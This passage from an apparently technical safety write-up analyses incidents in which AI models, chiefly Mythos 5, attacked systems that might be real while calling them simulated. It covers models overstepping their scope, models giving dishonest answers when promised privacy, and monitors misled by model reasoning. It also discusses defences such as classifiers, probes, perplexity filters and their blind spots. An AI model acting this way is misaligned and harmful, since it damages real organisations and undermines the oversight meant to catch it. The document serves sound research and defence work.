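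The rows for different models measure different actions, so only comparisons within a model are meaningful. The 94.5% also shows how lucky the research model's decision to stop was.

### Strong prior, poor updating or indifference?

The most charitable explanation is that the model had a strong prior that it was in a simulation. The prompt said there was no internet, and many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations. A perfect replica of the internet would show the same certificates and web pages as the real one, so for a reasoner who took that hypothesis seriously, most of the outputs had a likelihood ratio near 1. This explanation weakens the comparison between 79% and 1%, because the fresh copies saw each output without the briefing and so started from a different prior. They could have disagreed with the model in the run even if both weighed the evidence the same way.

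But a strong prior doesn't explain how Mythos 5's answers changed. Early in the run it readily acknowledged that it might be affecting real systems, so its prior had not ruled this out. Neutral evidence would have left this belief unchanged, and evidence of a real internet should have strengthened it. Under Bayes' rule, the rate of acknowledgment would have fallen from 88% to near zero only if the model had seen a lot of evidence for a simulation, and its fresh copies saw little.

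Poor updating fits these answers better, because they also shifted with things that were not evidence about the internet. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers ordinarily, in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that operators wouldn't read, and in about 40% after the setup had replaced a long history with a summary. In one exchange the model put the chance of a real target at 5%. Asked why it was proceeding, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%. When the researchers pressed it like this after it had admitted some risk, it switched to claiming certainty 56% of the time and stopped or cut back its actions 7% of the time. The promise of privacy may have changed what the model reported rather than what it believed, so these results are as much evidence of dishonest answers as of poor updating.

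The researchers looked for the unreported belief with natural language autoencoders. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes these as pairs of language models. One model turns a network's activations into a written description, and the other reconstructs the activations from that description. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these the description of its activations indicated that the environment was real. But the descriptions can contain made-up details, and Anthropic treats this result as inconclusive.

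The edited records most directly support the explanation that Mythos 5 was largely indifferent to whether its target was real. In replays from the point where it was about to commit to the upload, signs of a real system raised the share in which it remarked that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but hardly changed its actions. Even a small doubt should have stopped it. At a 5% chance that the target is real, attacking is wrong if it does more than 19 times as much harm to a real target as it does good in a simulated one. Mythos 5 was not completely indifferent, though, because it gave up its planned route in every replay that stated outright that the host was on the public internet. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead. Most plausibly, its belief that the target was real affected its actions only when it was nearly certain, and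 its reasoning kept it from getting that close to certainty.

Poor updating describes the research model better than it describes Opus 4.7. Fresh copies of the research model judged that 66% of the evidence in its deliberation pointed to a real system, but during the run it had read only 31% that way. When the researchers questioned it, it always conceded at least some bias. Its conduct depended on its conclusion, since it stopped in every replay that began with a true statement about the target. Opus 4.7 had the right belief about the target but never examined whether it had permission. In replays it raised that question 1.5% of the time, and information about permission was what changed its behaviour.

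To separate the three explanations, researchers would have to vary one thing at a time. They could change the prior without changing the evidence by deleting the statement about internet access from the prompt. To measure the updating, they could give fresh copies of the model the full briefing and ask how probable each output would be on the real internet and in a replica. They could then compare the ratio of those two probabilities with how far the model's belief moved in the run. To test for indifference, they could set the belief directly and watch how the model acts, as the researchers did when they supplied the first line of the research model's reasoning.

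Simulations built to resemble these incidents are less informative. In one, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In all the harmful runs the model had correctly called the situation fake in some way, so these runs can't distinguish a sincere belief from an excuse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a real case in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had switched on internet access deliberately, not through a misconfigured network. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

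### Matching the defence to the cause

When an attack works by giving the model misleading evidence, engineers can counter it by changing the prior or the context, for example with inoculation prompting during training or a warning in the prompt. In replays of the incidents, however, a warning soon lost much of its effect. Anthropic inserted a message reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when this message was the last thing in the context. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the message, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. The odds of stopping fell by a factor of 13.5 over those three turns, although the rule was still just as valid. Engineers therefore need to repeat an agent's rules before each risky action.

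Giving a model another option can change its behavior when giving it more evidence doesn't. The researchers told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every replay, it quit within four turns of finding its target gone. Training can also teach a model to accept failure, by giving it impossible tasks and rewarding it only when it does so. A version of Mythos 5 that received more of this training averaged 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

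Some inputs change a model's behavior without giving it evidence for anything, and engineers can try to catch them by filtering out unnatural text. A common measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token. A message whose tokens typically have a probability of 1 in 30 under a language model has a perplexity of 30, and a string whose tokens typically have a probability of 1 in 5,000 has a perplexity of 5,000. But code, tables and rare languages can also score high, and the filter misses any attack written in fluent prose. Suppose it catches 90% of attack strings and flags 0.5% of ordinary messages, and one message in 10,000 contains an attack string. In a million messages, it catches 90 attacks and raises about 5,000 false alarms.

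Input perturbation makes several copies of a prompt, changes a few random characters in each, and follows the majority of the replies. It relies on the fact that attack strings found by search often depend on exact characters. If such a string has an independent 20% chance of working in each altered copy, it works in a majority of five copies 5.8% of the time and a majority of nine 2.0% of the time. However, copies of the same request aren't really independent, and the defender must generate nine replies instead of one. A story remains readable with a few letters changed, so this defense should do little against roleplay or many-shot prompts.

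A classifier separate from the model under attack can judge the text or the proposed action. Anthropic later tested several on the three main incidents. The classifiers that block hacking requests to its released models would have triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack. When given only the models' actions, they still flagged more than 40% of turns in each record. Evaluators turn these classifiers off because they also block legitimate security work. The classifier that checks the actions of Anthropic's coding agent would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked like an ordinary exercise.

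A monitor that is itself a language model can be misled by the same reasoning as the model it watches. One such monitor, which reviews records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the actions as not real. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning everywhere would be a mistake, since the same monitor caught the research model's incident only because that model's reasoning mentioned the harm. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught both problems.

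Engineers can check a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. Probes take little extra compute because the network has already computed the activations they use. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, automated investigation and human response. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that an internal signal accompanies reward hacking (earning a score by cheating) and that probes detect it in real time.

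Engineers increasingly need these checks, but nobody yet knows how far to trust them. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* of December 3, Lindsey (2026) warns that models may do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems that way. Some of Anthropic's production monitors already rely on tools that describe a model's internal activity in words, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published a day earlier, likewise describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

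### Finding the cause of a failure

When a model complies with a request it should refuse, an engineer can narrow down the cause with four tests. The engineer should run all four with the product's own settings, especially its reasoning settings, and compare the results in log-odds instead of percentages.

Reordering the context is the easiest test to run. The engineer shuffles only the parts whose order means nothing, such as retrieved documents, and leaves the rules and the user's messages in place. If compliance varies widely between orders, position is part of the cause, and better evidence in the prompt won't remove its effect. The remedies are to keep the order constant, move the rules closer to the reply or let the model reason. The test report should give compliance for the worst order as well as the average. If compliance barely changes, the engineer can set position aside for this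 prompt and look at the content.

For the next test, the engineer replaces only the suspicious content, using neutral text with the same number of tokens in the same place. Suppose a model complies with a request 2% of the time when the request appears alone, 40% after a block of harmful examples and 25% after an equally long block of recipes. The harmful examples raised the log-odds of compliance by 3.5 and the recipes by 2.8, so about 80% of the shift doesn't depend on the harmful content, which only doubled the odds. Percentage points would make the content seem more important, accounting for 15 of the 38 added. This engineer should shorten contexts or train refusals in long ones before writing counter-examples. If the recipes had left compliance at 2%, the attack would depend on its content, and warnings or a change of prior would be the natural remedy. The engineer should use several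 kinds of neutral text and set a likelihood ratio for each beforehand.

A fitted curve is useful only if it predicts cases it wasn't fitted to. An engineer who wants to limit the number of examples in a prompt could fit the curve to prompts with up to 32 examples and predict compliance at 64 and 128. If the predictions hold on the log-odds scale, the curve can support a limit for prompts of that kind. Otherwise, the engineer should drop the crossover calculation and measure compliance on the long prompts directly. In either case, detecting rare failures takes many trials, because even zero failures in 300 independent attempts is compatible with a failure rate of about 1%.

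The last test compares recognition with refusal. The engineer records whether the model refuses a request, then measures recognition separately by asking about the request in a fresh chat and, where possible, by using a probe.

| | The model refuses | The model complies |
|---|---|---|
| It recognises the harm | The safeguard works on this case | The link to refusal is broken, the model has inferred a role that complies, or it gives the harm too little weight |
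| It doesn't recognise the harm | The refusal probably depends on wording and may fail under a paraphrase | The model has failed to infer the aim |

A model that fails to infer the purpose of a request may improve if it has to work that out before answering. More evidence of harm won't help a model that already recognises the harm but answers anyway. That model needs training that ties refusal to recognition, or a separate classifier that can block the reply. As with the flight recommendations, an engineer can tell whether recognition controls the decision only by changing what the model recognises.

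### Why an average doesn't bound the worst case

A model can pass all four tests and still fail on some inputs. As with the persona curves, an average attack success rate doesn't show how much success varies between prompts. A rate of 1% could mean that one prompt in a hundred works every time, and an attacker who finds that prompt can reuse it.

By Markov's inequality, an average success rate of 1% guarantees only that at most 2% of the tested prompts succeed half the time or more, since a larger share would push the average above 1%. Two per cent of all the prompts someone could write is still an enormous number. The guarantee also covers only the kind of prompt the engineer sampled, and a string found by search may not resemble any of the sampled prompts.

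Long runs create a similar problem. The research model stopped its attack within ten actions in 5.5% of replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would stop within 200 actions 68% of the time, but if the same disposition governs every stretch, it may never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Searching for failures gives better information about the worst case than sampling does. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system that looks for ways past the company's biological weapons classifiers. The company aimed for the system to match everything the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty program could find, and it marked that goal complete in October. But a search covers only the situations someone thought to include. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking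 exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope.
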